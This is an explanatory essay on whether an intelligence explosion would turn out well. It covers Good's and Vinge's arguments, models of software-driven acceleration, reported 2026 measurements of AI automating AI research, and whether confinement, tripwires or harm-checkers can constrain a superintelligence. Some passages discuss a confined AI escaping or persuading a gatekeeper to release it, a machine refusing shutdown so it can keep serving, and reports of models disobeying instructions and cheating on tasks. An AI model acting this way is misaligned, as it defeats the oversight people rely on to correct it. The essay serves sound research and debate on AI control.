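# Would an Intelligence Explosion Turn Out Well? The Arguments About Human Control and Cooperation

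## What an intelligence explosion is, and the ways it might turn out well

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, quickly raising their capability far beyond the human level. Its end point is superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the 1990s people more often spoke of the Singularity, meaning the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any means.

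The question of whether such a process would be good for people is as old as the question of whether it will happen. The British statistician I. J. Good raised both on the last page of a lecture he gave at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, and he left open whether the result would be a utopia or the end of humanity.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, spent most of the lecture on the perceptron, an early learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled loosely on networks of nerve cells. He also defined learning: an organization with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if it changes the procedure in response to experience and so tends to improve it. The method for changing the procedure is also a procedure, so the organization might learn to improve that method too, then the method for improving it,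 and so on.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would begin once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and set it to designing a better one. From then on, people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put its arrival between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. He got the date wrong, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. Whether the result was utopia or extermination would "depend on how the problem is handled by the machines", and his only advice was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

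Others had come close to this idea before him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about machine catastrophe, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured in 1949 on a critical size above which automata could explosively produce more complex automata. The timeline also includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many of them date to 1965. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

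1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine people need never invent anything again, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

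The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The fourth does not quite follow, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. One reply is that people designed the first such machine, so a machine that is better at design can improve on their work. This reply fails if people stumbled on the first machine through a process that nobody could extend. The words "and so on" rest on a much bigger assumption, which is that improvements do not become so much harder to find that the process stalls. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have questioned this.

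Under Good's condition in the last step, people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than working it out on their own. The machine will tell them honestly only if it is already docile. Control from outside therefore depends on the machine's own disposition, which is what control is supposed to guard against.

The condition also differs from Good's advice of 1959, when he wanted machines with the right aim. He now wanted a machine that would submit to control. A machine could meet either demand and fail the other. One that sincerely aims to serve people might refuse to let them switch it off because it can't serve them while it is off, and a perfectly docile one will serve a tyrant. Good still wanted the machine built, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

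### Vinge and the 1998 discussion

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name and took a darker view of it. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast included three routes besides AI: computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked with computers that each pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

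Vinge thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not pursued its consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that people could neither prevent the explosion nor keep the machine confined. He thought it would be worse than extinction for humanlike minds to survive as parts of larger ones, each so devoted to its one task that it would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors, and that those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly.

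Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson decided that conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to write comments on it, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could also join an open debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Good was invited to comment but did not. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and both went on to write much of the theory that people still argue over.

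### Whether anyone can say anything about it

One objection is that humans cannot predict what would follow an intelligence explosion, and so cannot know whether it would turn out well. Vinge wrote that writers of careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and elsewhere he described what lies past the Singularity as completely unknowable. lukeprog quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who already thought it unlikely in 1974 that a merely intelligent man could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

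Vinge argued that the new minds would differ from ours in kind, not just in speed. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. If the new minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, our models of what minds do will no longer apply, because we built all of them by watching creatures like ourselves.

The commentators of 1998 attacked this idea more than anything else. Bostrom, a philosopher, complained that people used one word for three different things: very fast progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought the claim of unpredictability was far stronger than its supporters realised, because it means that nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, not just that we know little. If so, nobody has a reason to try to steer the event toward a good result,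 because nobody can tell what any present action will lead to. The claim arguably also undermines pessimists' warnings, since they couldn't foresee a disaster either.

That is a drawback of accepting the claim, but the claim could still be true, since steering might really be pointless. The same goes for an objection by Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, which two of the others quoted with approval. Sandberg objected that "we cannot predict anything" ends discussion in much the way that "it is the will of God" does, and that it leaves people feeling helpless. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting such a claim, but it concerns the belief's effects on the people who hold it rather than whether the belief is true.

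Bostrom replied that a superintelligence's makers can influence what it values. Because it will have great power to arrange the world as it prefers, anyone who knows its values knows something important about the future. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can understand a good deal about minds quite unlike their own. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction suddenly becomes impossible. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, observed that predicting something only means giving some futures a higher probability than others, and that even the most powerful machine will be limited by the speed of light.

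Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He kept his intuition but retreated to a milder claim, that a superhuman world would be different in quality from ours and less knowable than past futures were. He added that if the change came slowly, people's lives would depend on their thinking about it in advance. His own essay had never really treated that world as impossible to predict, since it ranks outcomes from best to worst and compares people to someone who can nudge the start of an avalanche.

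Even the milder claim rules out some predictions. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can predict who will win, because he knows what the grandmaster is trying to do and how well the grandmaster plays, but he couldn't predict the moves without being a grandmaster himself. Similarly, detailed stories about what a superintelligence would build, and how, deserve very little trust. Arguments about what it would be trying to do, and whether people could still change that, deserve more trust, and they are the ones that bear on whether the explosion would be good for us.

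### Control, benevolence and cooperation

These arguments depend on three words that people use loosely. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that academics, AI companies and governments now discuss losing control at length without first defining control. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably.

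They think control takes four things. If a town wants clean water, for example, its people must be able to choose that goal and revise it when circumstances change. The town needs a working loop in which someone measures the water, someone decides what to do, someone acts, and then they measure again. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as a flood or a chemical spill (the technical term, from cybernetics, is "requisite variety"). And the parts of the system must not work against one another, as they would if the department that runs the pumps and the department that tests the water had conflicting goals. If the town loses any of the four, it has lost control of its water, whether or not anyone else has gained it.

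People can therefore lose control of what they care about through disruption alone, even if no machine takes over. It also makes no sense to ask whether there is control without asking who has it and at what level, since an arrangement that leaves a government or a company firmly in charge may leave everyone else with nothing.

Most writers on superintelligence use "human control" more narrowly, to mean people's ability to decide what a machine does, and to stop or change it, when they want something different from what it is doing. Only a disagreement can show whether people have this ability, because a machine that already does what they want looks the same whether or not it is obeying them. In Vinge's kindest future, the people who stay as they are might have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", but they would have no control over the machines. They might still have a fair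 amount of control in the wider sense used by Chin and colleagues, as long as they could go on setting goals for their own lives and reaching them.

Benevolence means caring about the good of others for its own sake, while cooperation means acting for joint benefit even when each party could gain in the short run by not doing so. The same conduct can come from either. A shopkeeper who gives honest change may care about his customers, or he may want them to come back, and the customers can't tell which. But if a stranger who is leaving town hands over too much money, a shopkeeper who only wants repeat business has no reason to return it. The stranger's case is the worrying one for people living beside a much more capable machine, because they may have little to offer it and no way to punish it for cheating them.

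### Four ways it might go well

The hopeful arguments since 1959 come down to four.

1. People stay in control and use it well. This is Good's docile machine in decent hands. It needs two separate successes, since the machine has to accept direction and whoever directs it has to want something that is also good for everybody else.
2. Goodness comes with intelligence. A mind that understands enough will see what is right and act on it, so nobody has to build the goodness in.
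3. The makers choose good values and manage to get them into the machine. Good's advice of 1959 belongs here. Nobody might be able to stop such a machine afterwards, and that would be all right if the makers chose well and made no mistake in the building.
4. Cooperation serves the machine's own interest. It may care nothing for people and still find that trade, reputation or the fear of retaliation makes it worth treating them well.

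Any one of these four routes would be enough, so a thorough pessimist has to rule out all of them. But the route has to keep working as the machines become more capable, which is harder than it sounds. A machine that benefits from cooperating while it is weak may stop benefiting later, and a person who could correct last year's system may not be able to correct the next one. The routes also support each other. As long as people keep some control, they can fix values that came out wrong, and if the values came out right, losing control will matter less.

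Nielsen's 1998 comment raised a possibility that fits none of the four. He noted that humans and bacteria can both plausibly be called the dominant species on Earth, and that they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise want a niche that people don't occupy. Vinge granted in reply that the best locations for such machines could be elsewhere, even on the surface of a neutron star, but he feared that second-rate superhumans would stay behind in our part of the world. This outcome would be lucky for people, but it would last only until the machines wanted something that people were using.

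Much depends on how long the change takes. Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, and that the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Controlling the machines and choosing their values well both take time, because people have to test each generation and fix what is wrong before the next one arrives. Speed also affects whether machines would cooperate out of self-interest, because a machine that gets far enough ahead of everyone else no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

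## How fast machines would pull ahead, and whether one project would win

People can correct a fault in a machine only if they have time to notice it, understand it and act on it. Suppose a company's safety review takes three months. At the ordinary pace of progress, most of what the reviewers learn still applies to the newest system when they finish. If progress ran ten times faster, those three months would bring two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress, and the review would describe a system that was no longer in use.

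In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds that faster progress means bigger jumps from one release to the next, so society loses the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. He also worries that a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all later systems if it helps build them.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, used a simple example in 2010 to show how the time could run out. Machines design their own successors, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If the first generation takes two years to produce the next, the following one takes a year, then six months, then three. The times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but overseers would fall behind well before the limit. If they need six months to respond to each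 new machine, they can keep up for only the first three generations. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published a version in 1985.

The example assumes that each doubling of speed takes the same amount of work. In most fields the easy improvements come first and later ones take more work, so the pace of progress depends on whether researchers speed up faster than the problems get harder.

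### Growth on fixed hardware

Chips take a long time to design and manufacture, and many sceptics expect this to hold back any explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore considers a case in which hardware stops improving once AI systems can do every task in AI research. Progress then has to come from software, which includes training methods, data, model design and everything else apart from the chips. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, so regulators could miss an explosion driven by software alone.

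The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research drives growth. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of S = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, and it is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L then rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes:

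growth rate of S = k · S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which gives these results:

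| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Idealised limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 7 years | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | just under 20 months | a little over 20 months |

With λ at 0.6, growth is mathematically explosive, but for the first few years it would be hard to tell from steady growth. With λ at 1, the last five of the ten doublings that make up the thousandfold gain happen within three months. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ were 0.12 and β were 0.1, r would still be 1.2, but the limit would be 36 years away.

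The six-month figure is realistic for today's human-led research. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models of equal quality has halved faster, about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chose six months as a figure between these two. A workforce of AI researchers far larger than today's human one would presumably start at a faster pace.

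We can estimate r from past growth rates. When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra researchers must have just offset the rising difficulty, and r equals software's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software doubled every six months while effort doubled every nine months, r would be 1.5. Forethought compared the two rates and concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

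The evidence for that "probably" is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and that the measures of effort behind them are poor. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields and what academic work contributes to the companies. The post recommends running experiments designed to measure r instead of analyzing the historical data further.

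Forethought also considered two obstacles that the simple model leaves out. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. It thinks both would slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating, since past improvements have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

In practice, hardware would improve too, and faster economic growth would fund more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled several research sectors that feed one another, together with an economy that spends part of its extra output on research. In one simple simulation, they automated all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. This isn't a forecast, because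 the equations break down at that point, but the simulation suggests that once software research needs no people, even a little automation in other sectors has a large effect on growth.

### When growth becomes vertical

Ord argues that models like these make infinite growth look too easy. In their formulas, software improves continuously, and each gain feeds instantly into the next. Real feedback loops run in steps, because people or AI systems must design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore never becomes infinite at a particular date, however quickly it grows.

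He proves that growth becomes vertical if and only if the generation lengths T_n add up to a finite time while the capability gains ΔA_n add up to infinity. If the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite, so growth never becomes vertical, even if each gain is far larger than the one before. If they shorten only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, and gains as small as 1/n are enough.

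In the table's fast case, where λ is 1, the five software doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. It is hard to see how software could double in 1.5 months when training runs last for months, unless each run brings several doublings at once.

Ord stresses that none of this makes an explosion safe. He thinks growth is more likely to be faster than exponential for a long stretch without ever becoming vertical. On his account, generation times fall as machines take over the work, so growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes a very fast exponential, then levels off near some limit. That limit might be set by the data, the chips or the kind of algorithm, and could be well short of the most intelligent machine possible. Even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year.

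Ord's analysis also implies that measurements of growth can be evidence for or against a vertical climb but can't settle whether one will happen, because that depends on the whole future course of growth. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a vertical climb, but it would never become one if the pattern continued. Ord would like AI companies to report their generation times, which almost nobody tracks.

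### Reasons to expect a stall

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the intelligence explosion hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't justified. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't find it in the best-known philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom. He also gives four reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, physical limits eventually stop exponential growth, and intelligence doesn't increase in proportion to computing power.

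His point about ideas has good data behind it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that is only a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same decades. Density therefore grew much faster than effort, with an r of about 5. Chips also needed increasingly expensive factories, which no number of researchers would have replaced, so we can't infer much about software from this figure. It does show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration.

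The argument about computing power also has a weakness. It usually rests on the observation that exponential growth in computing has brought only steady, linear gains in things like chess. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress is linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on the other, and nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence in general. This uncertainty weakens the case of confident believers in an intelligence explosion as much as it weakens Thorstad's.

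Bottlenecks are his most serious objection. If machines did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. At 99% it would go a hundred times faster. The speedup therefore depends almost entirely on the last few tasks that machines can't do, and on how long it takes to automate them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. That shifts the disagreement to how quickly automation spreads, which people can measure.

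### What researchers have measured

AI researchers now use AI in much of their own work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, some people see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tooling, comparable to the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to automate AI research, and therefore to transform the world more than any earlier technological revolution did. Interviews can only show what well-placed people believe, and these took place just before the figures began to change.

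Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the largest change. It said that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful, but a change that large is unlikely to be all error. The effect on the pace of research is smaller than it looks. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about a third faster.

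Those figures are part of the case made in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper dated 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

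According to Dong Jing's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), the paper puts central estimates of r at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If returns like these continued after full automation, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months, the pace also increases tenfold after about 18 months if λ is 1 and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, it takes almost seven years. Much of the forecast therefore depends on where r falls in the estimated range and on how fast software is already improving when full automation arrives.

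The work described in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian report, doesn't claim that the explosion has begun. It mentions several things holding it back: models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. But it says the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point.

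Anthropic was publicly cautious about its own pace. In August it said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the August report, where it called it plausible that the overall speedup had passed a factor of 2.

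METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then checked by having staff work at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and researchers. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on the pace of automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

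The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends on treating a one-point gain as equal progress at the top of the index and lower down, which is the problem Ord raised about chess.

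A doubling of pace could come from more spending or hiring rather than from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes probably played a part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

The staff rated their own productivity gains far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If a twelvefold gain in labour had only doubled the pace, λ would be about 0.28, much lower than in either of the accelerating cases in the table, and β would have to be lower still for growth to feed on itself. I would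 not rely on this estimate, because people tend to overrate how much their tools help them and the twelvefold figure came from informal polls and interviews. But the gap between 12 and 2 is what one would expect if something other than labour, such as the computing power for experiments, was limiting progress. METR, however, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

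Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

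The episode shows how easily people can be late to notice a change. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public August report understated the acceleration. So the company with the best view of its own progress may have been months late in recognising, or at least in announcing, a change that its threshold was meant to detect.

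Several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI models, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are now overreacting.

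None of these measurements yet shows an intelligence explosion. A company that doubles its speed and stays there has sped up once, whereas in an explosion each speed-up would lead to another. But the view that AI is ordinary tooling has become harder to defend, because AI, unlike spreadsheets, now does a quarter of the work of designing better versions of itself.

### Whether one project would win

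A fast explosion need not have a single winner. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky claimed that at some point a single AI would probably improve itself so quickly, over weeks or hours rather than years, that it would leave everything else on Earth far behind. People called this "foom". Hanson thought it very unlikely. He expected growth to speed up enormously one day, but he thought the gains would be spread across many projects that traded with one another and copied one another's ideas.

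Hanson's evidence was the long record of economic growth. On his reading, the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years while people lived by foraging, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within weeks. But farming and industry each began in particular places, and no early starter ended up owning the world, because their neighbours copied them or bought from them. He also thought innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, so no single team is likely to find more than a small share of them.

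Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of brains instead. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but built on much the same plan, and natural selection took only a few million years to get from something like a chimpanzee's brain to ours. The two species differ far more in what they can do than in how their brains are designed. Natural selection also couldn't use the intelligence it produced, whereas an AI could work on its own design. Yudkowsky distrusted the economic record because human brains had stayed much the same throughout it, so it couldn't show what happens when brains themselves improve. In his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast the dispute as one about the returns on reinvesting intelligence and called it an open problem.

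Neither of them described the present very well. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with the right insight might do it, but frontier AI has come from large companies with thousands of researchers and huge numbers of chips. A takeoff of hours or weeks also looks wrong so far, since the best-documented acceleration is a doubling of pace over about a year. Yudkowsky's evidence from brains has held up better than his prediction of a small team. As Forethought notes, GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Scaling up the same design did add new abilities, but it was expensive enough to make progress visible and fairly gradual.

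Hanson was right that progress would involve many organisations and many small improvements. The economic record he uses is less helpful on timing, because the present speed-up is concentrated in AI research and most of the economy has not seen a similar one. Recent evidence shows that improvements do transfer between projects, as Hanson expected, but also that a company can hold them back. Anthropic removed details from METR's report because other developers could use them to go faster. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were also unreleased, so competitors could neither test nor learn from them.

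How much a lead matters depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose two projects improve in the same way, three months apart, and never learn from each other. If software doubles every six months for both, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. In the accelerating case with λ at 1, the leader's advantage starts at about 1.4 times, but it is nearly fivefold 18 months into the leader's climb and about fiftyfold two months later, even though the follower is still only three months behind. GovAI warns of the same effect, saying that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

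This calculation assumes that none of the leader's methods leak. If the follower can copy them within a few weeks, the gap in time shrinks and so does the gap in capability. Several projects may then advance at about the same pace, and each powerful machine would face others. A minimum generation time also helps the follower, because once growth becomes a steady exponential, the ratio between the two projects' capabilities stops widening. To pull away permanently, a leader would therefore need lasting acceleration, secret methods and a sufficient supply of chips, all at the same time. However, it might need them for only a few months, and its rivals could find out too late that it had them.

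## Whether people could constrain a more intelligent machine from outside

Even if one project's machine gets far ahead of the others, it starts out on computers owned by its makers, who decide what it can read, what it can change and how long it runs. If these limits work, they constrain the machine whatever its goals are, so makers who got its values wrong could discover the mistake and try again.

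Bostrom calls this approach capability control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his four versions. The machine's makers can box it in by restricting its contact with the world, stunt it with poor hardware or data, set tripwires that shut it down automatically, or make it depend on a reward that people control.

### Drexler's confined machines and Vinge's replies

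The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines to arrive soon. According to Vinge, Drexler argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

Checking a machine's work is most effective when the results are easier to check than to produce. Anyone can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them, even if finding them would have taken years, so people don't have to trust the machine that found them. A new drug or a million lines of code is harder to check, because people would need to know everything it might do.

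Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He wrote that the prisoner would surely find a way to escape over some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, and a 12-hour break for the masters would last more than 1,300 years for the prisoner.

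The story assumes that the house has a way out, which the prisoner can't create just by thinking. His speed matters less than how much he can exchange with the outside world, because he learns about that world only as quickly as it responds. If his masters answer one question a day, he has thousands of years to reflect on each answer but gets very few answers. They can also switch him off after the first minute.

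People who confine a machine would still want useful answers from it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) repeats Chalmers's point that a completely sealed machine can't help with any real-world problem. Once the machine gives useful answers, its safety depends partly on the people who read them. Fox cites five role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, communicating only by text, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He succeeded in three. The experiments are weak evidence because the players kept their conversations secret, but they suggest that a gatekeeper can fail even against an opponent of human intelligence.

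Vinge's second reply was that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to work, would make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous product. Competition doesn't eliminate every safety feature. Car buyers want brakes, which protect them, but care much less about exhaust fumes, which mostly harm other people. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its owner too, but the owner would get most of the advantage and carry only a small share of the risk. Vinge's reply is therefore strong wherever rivals are racing and nobody can make them all accept the same limits.

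### Humans and rabbits

People will have advantages over the first superintelligent machines that rabbits never had over humans. They will design the machines, influence their goals, test early versions and get rid of the dangerous ones, and control the supplies they need to run. Vinge's observation that humans aren't the tools of rabbits shows that a more intelligent species doesn't serve a less intelligent one by default, but the plan for AI never relied on machines serving people by default.

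Still, designing something doesn't guarantee control over it. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but humans invented contraception. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead and inspect their work, but they don't design an AI model the way they design a bridge. They set up a training process and then study the result, a little like dog breeders. In an intelligence explosion, people design only the first machines, and each generation of machines designs the next. After enough generations, people might have almost no influence over the newest machine.

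The comparison also makes intelligence look more powerful than it is. A man alone in a field with no tools will rarely catch a rabbit. People dominate rabbits because they have fences, guns and roads, which took many people a long time to build. A machine with superhuman intelligence and nothing else would start out in the same position as the man.

### The proof that no perfect checker exists

Vinge relied on intuition, but Alfonseca and colleagues offered a mathematical proof in a 2021 journal paper. They assume that people have a precise definition of harm and a perfectly reliable set of control strategies, but someone still has to work out in advance whether a particular program will do harm.

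They call this the harming problem. A perfect checker would take any program R and any input D, which for a superintelligent machine includes the state of the world. It would always finish, and it would correctly say whether running R on D would harm people. A guard could then block the harmful programs and run the rest. The proof that this checker can't exist goes like this:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
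2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything. If T finishes, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if, and only if, T eventually halts.
4. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell us whether any program halts on any input.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so there is no perfect harm checker.

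To see why Turing's result holds, suppose a program could always predict correctly whether other programs would halt. We could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite, running forever if the predictor says it will halt and halting if the predictor says it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The safe will stay closed forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. Someone watching the program run would see it open the safe if it ever did, but could not show by watching that it never will.

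Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, explains in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that in practice, if the checker hasn't answered, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain a harmful machine.

### Why builders don't need a perfect checker

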